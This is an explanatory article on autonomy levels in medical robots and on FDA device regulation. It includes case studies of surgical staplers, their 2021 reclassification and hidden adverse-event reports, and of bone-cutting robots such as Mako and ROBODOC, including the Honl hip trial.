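# Autonomy in Medical Robots: Lower Procedural Risk, Less Human Control, and How Regulators Weigh Them

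## Autonomy levels, device approval and the question between them

Medical robots are powered, computer-controlled machines that position, steer or move an instrument in or on a patient's body. They differ widely in autonomy, which is how much they do without a person. Some move only as the surgeon's hand directs, while others make a plan from a scan of the patient and carry it out as the surgeon watches. Devices that few people would call robots can also have autonomy, such as a surgical stapler that senses how far it has compressed the tissue.

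Autonomy creates a problem for the regulators who decide which devices may be sold. Suppose two tools are used for the same operation. One does only what the surgeon's hand makes it do. The other measures the tissue and works out part of the movement itself, and patients seem to have fewer complications with it. Fewer complications are a reason to approve the second tool more easily, but the surgeon has less control over it and may notice a software error too late or not at all. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides such cases. For most devices, its reviewers start with how closely the new device resembles one already on the market, rather than with complications or the surgeon's control.

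### Six levels of autonomy

The usual scale for autonomy in medical robots comes from *Medical robotics*, a 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics* by Yang, Cambias and colleagues. They observed that engineers had defined levels of automation for road vehicles but nobody had done so for medical robots, and they proposed six levels, numbered 0 to 5, as one possible framework.

| Level | Division of work | Surgical example |
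|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The machine follows the user's commands | A remotely operated robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | The person keeps continuous control while the machine guides or restricts the movement | A robot whose software limits where the instrument may go |
| 2, task autonomy | The person starts and specifies a task, and the machine carries it out | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should run, and the robot sews it |
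| 3, conditional autonomy | The machine generates a plan, and the person selects or approves it | Software plans the shaping of a bone, the surgeon approves, and the robot mills |
| 4, high autonomy | The machine makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | No person is necessary | A "robotic surgeon" performs an entire operation |

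Yang and colleagues illustrated level 3 with a powered leg prosthesis, a type of robot already on the US market. They described level 5 as science fiction.

At level 1 the surgeon has continuous control of the robot. At level 2 control is discrete, meaning the surgeon starts the task and can stop it but no longer steers. The surgeon still supplies the details of the plan at level 2, whereas the machine proposes them at level 3. Yang and colleagues thought that the treating physician remains in control "to a significant extent" up to level 4. They saw a legal difficulty with robots at level 5, and possibly at level 4, because such robots would be practising medicine. FDA regulates devices and leaves the practice of medicine to the profession. They raised the possibility that FDA could certify the robot's design and the medical establishment could license the robot, as it licenses human surgeons.

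### The robots FDA had authorised by 2023

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a refined version of the scale to survey the US market in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They searched FDA's records from January 2015 to December 2023 for 510(k) clearances and De Novo grants. A 510(k) clearance allows a company to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. A De Novo grant covers a new low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand, and the team identified 49 distinct robots. FDA had first cleared 15 of them before 2015, and they reappeared in the records during the search period with added capabilities.

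| Level | Robots | Through 510(k) | Through De Novo | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 (86%) | 38 | 4 | 13 (31%) |
| 2 | 4 (8%) | 3 | 1 | 3 (75%) |
| 3 | 3 (6%) | 3 | 0 | 3 (100%) |
| All | 49 | 44 | 5 | 19 (39%) |

(Lee and colleagues give the routes as totals; the split by level follows from their list of the seven robots at levels 2 and 3.)

The last column may reflect a rule that more autonomy calls for more evidence from patients, but the pattern rests on seven machines, and the type of operation could explain it equally well. More surprisingly, novelty rather than autonomy decided the regulatory route in this sample. All three robots at level 3 came through 510(k), the route for devices that resemble an existing one, called a predicate: TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee replacements; Mona Lisa 2.0, which positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies;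 and ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. Four of the five robots that needed the De Novo route because they had no predicate are at level 1.

Lee and colleagues did not search the premarket approval database, which covers the highest-risk devices, so their count excludes any robot approved by that route. They also left out radiotherapy robots and hand-held instruments that do not work with a robot, such as a free-standing stapler, however advanced its sensing. The 86% therefore describes moderate-risk surgical robots, and the figure for medical devices in general could be quite different.

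FDA's terminology does not fit the seven robots above level 1 well. Lee and colleagues report that since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", because it holds that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. A robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches a monitor does not obviously fit that description. Later writing has also overstated the robots' autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the 6% figure for level 3 but describes those robots as capable of suturing and handling tissue, although none of the three sutures.

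### Why a level is not a risk grade

The autonomy level describes who decides and who acts. Lee and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of danger, since risk depends on the procedure. In their review, the hair-transplant robot is at level 3, while every robot for neurosurgery or chest surgery is at level 1. The harm an error does depends on the tissue being operated on, so a bad decision by the hair-transplant robot destroys some hair follicles, whereas a slip with one of the others can kill the patient.

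Yang and colleagues predicted that the risk of harmful malfunction will rise as human oversight falls and as robots perceive, decide and act more for themselves. That is plausible, but they offered no data for it, and it concerns only part of the risk. The total harm from a device depends on how often it errs, how often somebody catches the error in time, and how bad the uncaught errors are. More autonomy probably makes people less likely to catch an error in time, but it may reduce the number of errors if the machine is steadier or better informed than a clinician. It has no fixed relation to how bad the uncaught errors are. A tool can therefore rank higher on the autonomy scale and still harm fewer patients, which is what makers of sensing and self-moving tools claim.

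Some surgeons would instead base the regulatory tiers on irreversibility. In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft white paper for a US society of surgeons, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2025) point out that a doctor can often cross-check a wrong diagnostic suggestion but cannot undo a wrong cut. Their top tier includes any technology that can independently start an irreversible action. This test seems a better guide to danger than autonomy level alone, but the draft shows that it is hard to apply. It places semi-autonomous instruments in the middle tier and semi-autonomous systems in the top one, and two of its top-tier examples, MIRA and Versius, are robots it describes as assisting the surgeon.

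Experts also grade the same machine differently. Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots, which make up most of the surgical robots in use, at level 0, meaning no autonomy, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1, meaning a little. The grades for bone-milling robots vary more, because experts disagree about whether to grade the planning or the cutting. Lee and colleagues grade TSolution One at 3, because its software proposes a plan that the surgeon may revise. *Surgery 4.0*, a paper on the digital operating room, assigns robots that mill bone to level 4, because they remove tissue as a programmed sequence and not by hand. One could even argue for level 2 where the surgeon has drawn up the plan, since the robot then performs a specific task that a person started and specified.

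Some robots combine functions at different levels of autonomy. CorPath GRX, a robot for work inside blood vessels, is controlled by joystick, which is level 1, but it also has automated movements that help with navigation. Lee and colleagues grade every robot by its highest function, so they place it at level 2, even though that function may occupy only a small part of the operation. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes a technical report from the international standards bodies in which an assessor looks separately at four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. This profile is probably more useful to a regulator than a single grade, because a device that only monitors and a device that only executes fail in quite different ways.

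### Device classes and the three routes to market

US law grades devices by class, and autonomy plays no part in the definitions. Congress created the classes in 1976, and FDA, in *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guidance on the main review process, explains them as follows. For a class I device, general controls such as registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice are enough. For class II they are not enough, but FDA knows the device type well enough to add special controls, for instance performance standards or a patient registry. For class III, FDA lacks the information to write adequate controls, and the device either sustains life, matters greatly for preventing impairment, or presents a potentially unreasonable risk. (The European Union has a scheme of its own, with four classes.)

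Class III therefore reflects missing knowledge as well as danger. This matters for novel tools, because the law puts every new device in class III automatically, however harmless it may be, until FDA finds it equivalent to a device in a lower class or reclassifies it. There are three ways forward:

- With a **510(k)**, the manufacturer shows substantial equivalence to a predicate, and the new device joins the predicate's class. The standard is comparative.
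- With a **De Novo** request, the manufacturer of a low- or moderate-risk device without a predicate asks FDA to place it in class I or II. Since 2012 companies have been able to do this directly, without first failing a 510(k) review. A successful request creates a new device type, and later devices may then use the first one as their predicate.
- With **premarket approval (PMA)**, the manufacturer of a class III device must show a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence.

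Nearly all devices that need review before sale take the first route. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a defence of the 510(k) test, put the share at about 98%, though that is an older estimate. Every robot in the review by Lee and colleagues is in class II, which they trace to a precedent from 1993. That year FDA cleared the first surgical robot, AESOP, an automated system for positioning the endoscope, through 510(k) as a class II device, and later robots followed it.

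Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through PMA. The 510(k) route took 10 months from filing to clearance, and the PMA route took 54 months from first contact with FDA to market. These figures give only a rough idea of how much the route matters to a company, because the two intervals start and end at different points, companies supplied the numbers, and the survey dates from 2010 according to the editorial's reference list (its text gives 2014). A large gap is still plausible. Yang and colleagues feared that it would hurt start-ups most, and Lee and colleagues add the medical specialties with small device markets.

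### The substantial equivalence test, step by step

Under the 2014 guidance, reviewers work through a fixed sequence in a 510(k):

1. The manufacturer names a predicate, and FDA checks that it is legally on the market.
2. FDA compares the intended uses. If they differ, the device is not substantially equivalent and the review stops.
3. FDA compares materials, design, energy source and other features, including software. If these are the same, the device is equivalent.
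4. If they differ, FDA considers whether the differences raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". If they do, the device is not equivalent and the review stops.
5. If they do not, FDA decides whether the proposed test methods are acceptable, and then whether the results show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Most of the difficulty for a smarter tool lies in step 4. FDA defines a different question as one that the new technology raises, that did not apply to the predicate, and that poses a significant concern. One of its examples is a tool for dissecting embryos. The predicate cuts mechanically, while the new device uses electrical energy, for instance a laser. Both have the same purpose, but the laser produces heat, so reviewers must find out how heat affects an embryo. That question did not apply to the mechanical tool, so the new device fails the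 test.

Another of FDA's examples is closer to the puzzle of the safer tool. The predicate goes through the patient's mouth into the throat and holds the airway open. The new device stays outside the body and pulls the soft tissue forward with a vacuum on the neck. It fails the comparison, even though most people would guess that it is gentler, because continuous suction might affect the nerves in the neck, an issue the predicate never raised.

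In both cases the review ends at step 4, where reviewers consider what kind of risk the device poses. They do not use performance data to judge the amount of risk until step 5. FDA would therefore not weigh even excellent evidence of fewer complications in the 510(k), although it could do so afterwards in a De Novo or PMA review.

The result of step 4 then depends largely on how broadly a reviewer frames a question. FDA also gives the example of a knee implant with a new coating. Reviewers need to know whether the coating is compatible with the body and whether it affects how the implant stays fixed. Those questions applied to the old coating too, so the new implant passes step 4. The answer is less clear for a hypothetical cutting tool that halts by itself when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. Reviewers would also have to ask whether a plain cutter cuts cleanly, but not whether it halts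 at the right moment or what happens to a patient when it halts halfway through for no good reason. The guidance does not settle whether these questions about halting are new or variants of the old question of whether the tool cuts where it should, so a reviewer could treat them either way.

The rules on predicates can add to the difficulty. FDA does not let a company use a "split predicate", which takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another device with a different use. The maker of the self-halting cutter could not cite an ordinary cutter for its use and a sensing device with some other purpose for its technology. The maker may add a feature that does not change the use or the risks, such as FDA's example of a thermometer in a urinary catheter. But a sensor that controls the blade changes the risks, as it is intended to.

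The plain tool in the opening example will therefore usually have a predicate device, often a long series of them, while the smarter and perhaps safer tool may not. Guzman and colleagues argue more generally that the classification system suits devices with fixed functions, and that staplers that sense compression and instruments that move themselves no longer fit that description.

This happens less often in practice than the wording suggests. FDA states in the same guidance that it rarely refuses a device at step 4, and the three level 3 robots all passed. Guzman and colleagues mention Maestro, a robot whose AI feature controls the camera during keyhole surgery, which went through 510(k), while MIRA and Versius had no clear predicates and took the De Novo route. The refusal rate somewhat understates the obstacle, since a company that foresees trouble will go straight to De Novo or drop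 the project, and neither counts as a refusal. Still, US practice burdens a device much more for being the first of its type than for being autonomous. The company that makes the first machine pays for the De Novo request or the PMA. After a De Novo grant, companies with similar machines can use the first one as their predicate.

The same mechanism can also be too lenient. Lee and colleagues describe "predicate creep", in which each clearance permits a modest change from the last and the changes add up to a machine far more complex than the one FDA originally examined. Clinical data are not a reliable check on this. FDA wrote in 2014 that its main device office requested them for fewer than 10% of 510(k)s. Lee and colleagues add that the main safeguard for robots at levels 2 and 3 has so far been the surgeon, who must review and approve what the machine will do. They doubt that this will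 be enough at higher levels.

Congress foresaw both dangers. In a passage that FDA reproduces in its earlier *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the House committee behind the 1976 law wanted reviewers to read "substantially equivalent" narrowly only where safety and effectiveness required it. This leaves FDA to decide case by case how narrowly to read the term.

### What a benefit-risk assessment compares

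If a device passes step 4, FDA compares its benefits and risks with those of the predicate. This is the first point at which a safety advantage counts. FDA describes the method in *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) and calls it fundamentally different from a De Novo or PMA review, in which the device's own benefits must justify its risks.

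If the new device offers at least as much benefit at no more risk, FDA will generally find it equivalent and does not recommend a formal assessment. If it offers less benefit at more risk, FDA will generally find it not equivalent. The assessment is for cases where risk rises but benefit does not fall, or where benefit falls but risk does not rise. FDA then considers how large, likely and lasting each benefit and harm is, and how certain the evidence is.

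Two of its hypothetical cases show how FDA might decide. In the first, a powered bone cutter for spinal surgery cuts deeper than its predicate and so endangers nerves and arteries, but it shortens the operation and reaches awkward places more easily. Animal tests suggest that the injuries would be rare, and the labelling gives surgeons instructions for choosing the right size, so FDA would probably clear it. In the second, a low-power laser for toenail fungus is safer than its predicate, but FDA would probably refuse it because fewer patients respond and the trial data are inconsistent.

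A safer device receives no extra credit, because the finding is "equivalent" whether the new tool halves the old one's complications or only matches them. As a partial exception, FDA may accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks for technological improvements that matter to public health than it would for an established technology, provided that other factors balance the uncertainty. A sensing or self-moving tool might qualify, though FDA decides this case by case.

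FDA's 2018 list of factors does not include human control. A reviewer who worries that surgeons will lose the ability to intervene has to express that concern through a listed factor, such as a higher probability of harm, greater uncertainty, or a risk that training and warnings must reduce. This is workable when the loss of control leads to countable injuries, but much less so when the machine performs well in every test and the concern is about a rare case that no test included.

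## Surgical staplers: a simple tool and its sensing version

In a manual surgical stapler for internal use, the surgeon's grip drives the staples. In a powered one, a motor drives them, and in a tissue-sensing one, the motor also adjusts to the tissue. All three do the same job, so they closely resemble the pair of tools in the opening example. FDA kept internal staplers in its lowest risk class for three decades, then moved them to a higher one after tens of thousands of reports of malfunctions and injuries.

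### How a stapler seals tissue, and how it fails

The surgeon clamps the jaws of a linear stapler on the tissue and fires, according to *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*, a guide from ECRI, an organisation that investigates device accidents. The stapler drives rows of staples into both sides of the intended cut, and a knife follows immediately between them. A circular stapler instead presses an anvil against the end of a cartridge. Surgeons use it mostly to join two ends of the gut (an anastomosis).

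Before firing, the surgeon chooses a cartridge of staples that close to a particular height. If the tissue is too thick for that height, the staple legs cannot fold properly and the staple line may open. If the tissue is too thin, the staples may hold it too loosely to stop bleeding. Some failures are obvious at once, but a leak from the gut may appear only after the patient has left the operating theatre, and it can lead to abdominal infection and death.

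The surgeon has to judge tissue thickness without a reliable gauge. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), the order that moved staplers to class II, notes that no standardised method exists for measuring thickness accurately during an operation. A manual stapler gives a rough clue, because the surgeon can feel how much force the handle needs. FDA's *Safe Use of Surgical Staplers and Staples* (2021), a letter to clinicians, advises them that a handle that is hard to squeeze may mean they need a different staple size. A basic powered stapler removes that clue because a motor does the squeezing.

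### What the sensing version measures and controls

Signia, a powered stapler made by Medtronic, is an example of the sensing type. Medtronic describes its "Adaptive Firing" feature as a way to put the feel of a manual stapler onto a display. It works in three steps:

1. As the jaws close, the stapler measures the clamping force and shows the surgeon a reading.
2. The software sets the firing speed from that measurement.
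3. During firing the stapler keeps measuring the force, and the software slows the motor in response.

The computer is in the handle, with the screen on top, according to HospiMedica's *surgical stapler supports minimally invasive surgery*. Medtronic's current product page, *Intelligent surgical stapling*, adds that the system adjusts the clamping force as well as the speed.

Staples form less reliably when a stapler drives them quickly through thick tissue. In Medtronic's bench tests, the share of malformed staples ranged from zero to 25% and was highest at the fastest speed in the thickest tissue.

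Slowing down is a milder intervention than stopping, and some staplers can also limit their own operation. *Surgical Staplers and Staples for Internal Use* (2021), FDA's labelling guidance, lists among a stapler's safety mechanisms built-in methods for "assessing and/or limiting operation" when the tissue is outside a preset range. If a stapler stops before it fires, the surgeon can still change the cartridge or sew by hand. Stopping halfway through firing is more dangerous, because the staple line is then incomplete and the jaws may still be closed on a blood vessel. The hypothetical self-halting cutter poses the same problem, and FDA names misfiring and locking among the possible results of faulty hardware or software in powered staplers.

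The surgeon still makes nearly all the decisions. The surgeon judges whether the tissue is healthy enough to staple, picks the cartridge, positions the jaws, checks that no clip or other organ lies between them, and decides whether to fire. The stapler controls little beyond force and speed, though one could call this level 2 autonomy.

Force sensing also addresses only some stapling failures. Slower firing should help in thick tissue, but it has no obvious benefit where the tissue is too thin for the staples, or where a poor blood supply will stop the join from healing however well the staples form.

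### Three decades in the lowest class

In 1988, FDA put staplers in class I, in a group called "manual surgical instrument for general use". In its proposal to change this, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019), FDA explained that it had chosen class I because surgeons had used staplers for many years and general controls seemed sufficient. In 1989, FDA exempted instruments in the group from 510(k) review if they used the same materials as devices sold before 1976. In 1994, it exempted 148 types of class I device, including staplers, because it considered the submissions "unnecessary for the protection of the public health".

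The staples were in class II and needed clearance, so the law oddly required more review of the staple than of the stapler that formed it. Staplers mounted on surgical robots were also in class II, although FDA later concluded from the adverse event reports that they carried the same risks as other internal staplers. Powered hand-held staplers belonged to the same class I group as manual ones, despite the group's name. Some staplers did have a 510(k) clearance, so the exemption was broad but not complete.

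### The adverse event reports, public and hidden

In 2019 the FDA published two counts of reports on internal staplers and their staples. It counted reports on both because a badly formed staple usually indicates a problem with the stapler.

| | Public database, January 2011 to March 2018 | Public and non-public reports, 2011 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | over 9,000 | 11,181 |
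| Malfunctions | over 32,000 | 98,404 |
| All reports | over 41,000 | 109,997 |

The first column comes from FDA's proposal, and the second from a later FDA report that ECRI summarised. The periods differ by nine months, but most of the gap arose because FDA had allowed some manufacturers to file malfunctions as "alternative summary reports", which went into an internal database. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* put the number of undisclosed reports at more than 56,000. In 2016, FDA posted fewer than 100 stapler injuries publicly while it accepted nearly 10,000 reports into the internal database. The two counts of deaths are close because companies could not file deaths that way.

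A surgeon who checked the public database would therefore have seen a fairly safe product. Doug Kwazneski, a surgeon who published a survey of stapler failures in 2013, told KFF Health News that he had searched it and found nothing, though every surgeon he had worked with had experienced a failure. Manufacturers lost access to the hidden reporting route for staplers in February 2019, and FDA announced the end of the whole programme that May.

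The reports do not give a rate, because they do not include the number of times surgeons used a stapler. For that, FDA reviewed 30 clinical studies. Staplers malfunctioned in between 0 and 19.2% of patients, with a median of 1.8%. About three quarters of the malfunctions had no major consequence for the patient, but roughly one in seven forced the surgeon to convert to open surgery, and a similar share caused serious bleeding. (Some did both.)

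Experts disagree about how much of the harm comes from the device and how much from its use, which affects how much sensing could help. ECRI's investigations found that the stapler mostly worked as intended, and that the harm came from tissue that was too thick or too thin, clamping on a clip or another instrument, or other misuse. In the death reports, FDA found misfiring, difficulty in firing or misapplied staples in 195 of 366 cases, and use error as an established contributing factor in only 11. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because "misapplied" includes staples of the wrong size, which may be the surgeon's choice. A sensing stapler could plausibly prevent some errors involving tissue thickness, but not failures caused by a broken part.

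### Had FDA mistaken simplicity for safety?

The name of the 1988 group suggests that FDA thought of a stapler as an ordinary hand tool, but its stated reason was that surgeons had long used staplers without any known problem that seemed to need more than general controls. Simplicity and familiarity are poor guides to the harm done when a staple line opens inside the abdomen. Of the 366 deaths, 159 involved an opened staple line or malformed staples. Because of the exemption, FDA did not routinely see test data before a stapler went on sale, and outsiders did not see the malfunctions afterwards because the reports were hidden.

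The history is therefore good evidence against approving a tool without close review just because it is simple, but much weaker evidence in favor of the sensing stapler. FDA's totals combine manual and powered staplers, and a report does not prove that the stapler caused the harm. Simple staplers could account for most of the deaths merely because surgeons used them most.

### The special controls of 2021

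An advisory panel voted unanimously for class II in May 2019, and FDA made the change final in October 2021. Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, the two leading manufacturers, broadly supported it, as MedTech Dive reported. The new rules also cover staplers that were already on sale. FDA requires:

- tests of how staples form in the thickest and thinnest tissue for each staple type, of the strength and integrity of the staple line, and of whether it stops bleeding in living tissue;
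- human factors testing, to show that clinicians who have read the instructions can choose and use the stapler correctly;
- evidence on biocompatibility, sterility, shelf life and the cleaning of reusable parts;
- labelling that warns of known hazards, lists compatible staples and identifies any safety mechanisms;
- for manual staplers only, a measurement of firing force under worst-case conditions;
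- for powered staplers only, tests of electrical, thermal and mechanical safety and of electromagnetic compatibility, together with software verification, validation and hazard analysis.

The last two items show how FDA treats added technology. Adding a motor removes one test, because the surgeon no longer supplies the force, but adds several others. The extra tests seem fair, since a manual stapler has no software that can fail. The panel was divided on whether to require a patient registry, and FDA decided against it. A registry could have recorded how often each kind of stapler was used and how the patients fared, which is the data needed to compare them.

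### Do powered and sensing staplers harm fewer patients?

Most of the clinical evidence concerns powered circular staplers. *Current evidence on powered versus manual circular staplers in colorectal surgery*, a meta-analysis, covers all the published comparisons, only one of which is a randomised trial.

The retrospective studies conflict. *Real-life introduction of powered circular stapler for esophagogastric anastomosis* compared manual and powered staplers for joining the oesophagus to the stomach. Among matched patients, the join leaked in 20.4% of those with a manual stapler (ten leaks) and 4.1% of those with a powered one (two leaks), so the large difference is based on few leaks. Deaths within 90 days did not differ significantly in the full cohort.

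*Short-term outcomes associated with the use of a new powered circular stapler* compares the two types in rectal surgery, with weighting to balance the groups. The odds of a leak were 42% lower with the powered stapler (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.98), while blood loss during the operation was similar. The leak result is probably less certain than the published interval suggests. The study recorded only 14 leaks, and a simple calculation from that number gives an interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.7 at its narrowest. The weighting may have made the sample appear larger than it was.

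A third comparison, *Impact of powered circular stapling devices on anastomotic leakage rates*, found leaks in 11.8% of matched colorectal patients with manual staplers and 9.7% with powered ones, and its authors judged the rates similar. The percentages imply about 93 patients in each group, with 11 leaks in the manual group and 9 in the powered group. These results are compatible with anywhere from about 11 fewer to about 7 more leaks per 100 patients with powered staplers, so the study does not show that the two types are equally safe. A trial would need around 3,400 patients in each arm to reliably detect a true difference of two percentage points.

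The same paper examines who produced the earlier favourable results. Four of the six retrospective studies in a meta-analysis by Fiorello and colleagues found fewer leaks with powered staplers. Three of those four had authors who had disclosed consultancy work for the stapler's manufacturer. Only one of the three independent studies favoured the powered device, and it probably compared recent patients with earlier ones. This is a good reason to give the pooled benefit less weight, though it does not prove bias.

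None of these comparisons isolates the effect of sensing. A powered stapler may do better because a motor holds the instrument steadier than a squeezing hand does, which would not be evidence for adaptive firing. The evidence for sensing itself comes mainly from the manufacturer's laboratory. Medtronic's *Your smart companion* claims 50% stronger staple lines and a threefold reduction in malformed staples. The sources in Medtronic's *The Signia™ stapling system* are internal test reports, including one on 243 firings in pig tissue, and the company cautions that such results may not match performance in patients. The mechanism is plausible, since malformed staples cause leaks and bleeding, but nobody can yet say how many leaks or bleeds the sensing prevents in patients, if any.

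### No regulatory credit for sensing

FDA does not treat the sensing version as lower risk in its staplers order or its labelling guidance, and there is no sign that a regulator elsewhere does. In the guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to state on the label whether a stapler can check tissue thickness or limit its own operation. This tells the buyer about the feature but does not reduce the evidence the manufacturer must submit.

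The 2021 order requires labels to warn against stapling tissue outside the stated thickness limits, unless "available information" shows that the warning does not apply. A manufacturer whose stapler reliably does not fire on such tissue could perhaps argue that it no longer needs the warning. Removing the warning would change the label but would not make the route to market easier.

FDA does not reward an advantage in its clearance decisions either. Its *Total Product Life Cycle* database page for this device type listed 11 clearances by September 2026, all as "substantially equivalent". FDA (2024) used the same words when it cleared a powered stapler from Lexington Medical.

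The newer adverse event reports also cannot show whether sensing staplers harm fewer patients, because FDA's totals combine manual, powered and sensing models. FDA lists 109 reports for 2023 and 1,126 for 2024, a tenfold increase that looks more like a change in how companies file reports than in how staplers perform. These totals exclude reports filed under the separate code for staples, so they are not comparable with the counts that led to the reclassification.

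## Bone-cutting robots: one limits the surgeon's hand, the other cuts by itself

Sensing staplers take over too little of the surgeon's work to be a good test of what autonomy does. Robots for hip and knee replacement take over more, and some do the same job with very different amounts of human control. These operations involve removing worn bone and shaping the rest to fit an implant. With Stryker's Mako, the surgeon moves the saw, and a robotic arm resists when the blade reaches a planned boundary. ROBODOC and its successor, TSolution One, mill the planned shape themselves while the surgeon watches and can stop them.

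Mako is an example of robot assistance (level 1), while Lee and colleagues grade TSolution One at level 3. Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues also put TSolution One at level 3 in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2024). But they put ROBODOC at level 0 for its first hip operation and at level 2 for knees, although the robot milled bone from a computer plan in both.

### From scan to cut

The manufacturers' summaries describe how the robots work. FDA (2015) published Mako's summary for its total knee application, and Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reproduces the summary for the TSolution One's total knee application. The two robots follow much the same first three steps but differ in the last three.

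1. The patient has a CT scan, and software builds a three-dimensional model of the bones from it.
2. The surgeon chooses the size and position of the implant on the model. Mako's software turns this plan into a boundary for the saw. TSolution One's software turns it into a control file that sets the arm's movements in advance.
3. The surgeon registers the plan to the patient, which means showing the computer where the real bone lies. The surgeon touches points on the bone with a probe, and the software finds the position in which those points best fit the model. Mako follows the probe with a camera, while TSolution One tracks it mechanically. (An early version of ROBODOC needed three metal pins in the bone before the scan.)
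4. The bone is then ready for cutting. With Mako, the surgeon pushes the saw and the arm keeps it inside the boundary. With TSolution One, the arm moves the cutter along its programmed path.
5. If the leg moves, Mako's camera follows the thigh bone and shin bone, so the boundary moves with them. With TSolution One, the team fixes the leg to the robot and puts two small markers in the bone. After a shift, the surgeon uses the markers to recover the registration.
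6. To stop Mako, the surgeon only has to stop pushing or let go of the trigger. TSolution One continues unless something interrupts it, so the surgeon has to press a stop button on a hand-held control.

### Where a registration error goes

Suppose the registration is wrong by three millimetres. Both robots will then cut accurately in the wrong place.

A three-millimetre error shifts Mako's boundary, so the arm lets the surgeon remove too much bone on one side and blocks the saw too early on the other. Because the surgeon is holding the saw and looking at the bone, a large error may be obvious from where the blade is heading. The same error in TSolution One shifts the whole milled shape. The surgeon has to see this in the wound or on the monitor, understand it and press the button to stop the robot, and by then the robot has already removed some of the bone.

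This is a real advantage of Mako for large errors, but probably a much smaller one for errors of a degree or two, which a surgeon is unlikely to see with either robot. The boundary could even give false reassurance, because a surgeon used to pushing until the arm resists has little reason to doubt it. The best time to catch a registration error is before the first cut. The surgeon can do this equally well with either robot, for instance by touching a known landmark with the probe and comparing its position with the one shown on the screen.

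Some errors arise before registration. *Irregular rotation and shift of computer-assisted femoral stem implantation in THA* (2003) concerns the two milling robots then available for hips. A bar on the patient's leg recorded any movement during the planning scan. The manufacturers claimed this method was highly accurate, but surgeons had still reported misplaced implants. If the patient moves during a scan and nobody corrects for it, the resulting model is distorted. Mako also plans from a CT scan, so its boundary could be wrong for the same reason.

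The plan also covers only bone, so a robot with a perfect scan and perfect registration can still injure a muscle or tendon on its way to the bone.

### ROBODOC's early use and the Honl trial

ROBODOC was first used on a patient in 1992, for a hip replacement in Sacramento, California, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, a blog post by the insurer Medmarc. The robot was meant to improve the fit of hip stems implanted without cement. In the conventional operation, the surgeon hammers rasps into the thigh bone to make room for the stem. Engineers hoped that a cavity milled by the robot would fit the stem more closely, so that bone would grow onto the implant and patients would have less thigh pain.

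Surgeons in Europe adopted the robot while US surgeons were still testing it in trials. According to *Evidence for robots*, Martin Börner, a surgeon in Frankfurt, reported encouraging early results from 300 hip operations. He then performed the first 100 knee replacements with ROBODOC, starting in 2000. According to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*, his team had to finish five of the 100 by hand because of technical problems. They reported that 97 of the knees matched the planned alignment with no error, which probably reflects coarse measurement more than the robot's accuracy.

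A randomised trial in Germany had much less favourable results. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, assigned 80 patients to manual surgery and 74 to ROBODOC. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), the system failed and the surgeon finished by hand. The trial's comparison of dislocations and revisions (repeat operations on the implant) excluded those 13 patients.

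| | ROBODOC | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mean operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Mean difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Mean angle between stem and thigh bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Dislocated hips | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Revisions for repeated dislocation or a marked limp | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

As its designers intended, the robot left patients' legs closer to equal length and set the stems straighter in the bone. Patients in the robotic group also scored better on some measures of hip function at six and twelve months, but the advantage was gone by two years. Their hips dislocated more than four times as often. Leaving out the 13 failed operations does not explain this difference, because even if they had been counted and none of those hips had dislocated, the robotic group's rate would still have been 15%, against 4%.

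In every revision operation, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage during the robotic operations had caused the extra dislocations. If they were right, accurate cutting did not prevent the injury, because the plan did not include the injured tissue. Supervision did not prevent it either, although the surgeons were present and could stop the robot.

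However, Honl's trial involved only two surgeons at one hospital. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes*, a meta-analysis of randomised hip trials, records that the surgeons reached the joint from the front and side, a route that passes close to the gluteus medius. In an American ROBODOC trial, Bargar and colleagues went in from behind and found no significant difference in revisions, as *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports. The harm in Honl's trial may therefore have come from using this robot with this surgical approach rather than from automatic milling in general.

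Evidence also suggests that milling prevented some injuries. The same review of patient outcomes describes a trial by Nishihara and colleagues in which five thigh bones broke during hand rasping, significantly more than with the robot. In another trial, of 71 patients, severe embolic events (material from the bone entering the bloodstream) were less common with ROBODOC. Both findings make sense, because the robot does not hammer anything into the bone. The more autonomous tool therefore seems to have lowered some risks but, at least in one hospital, raised another that its designers had not planned for.

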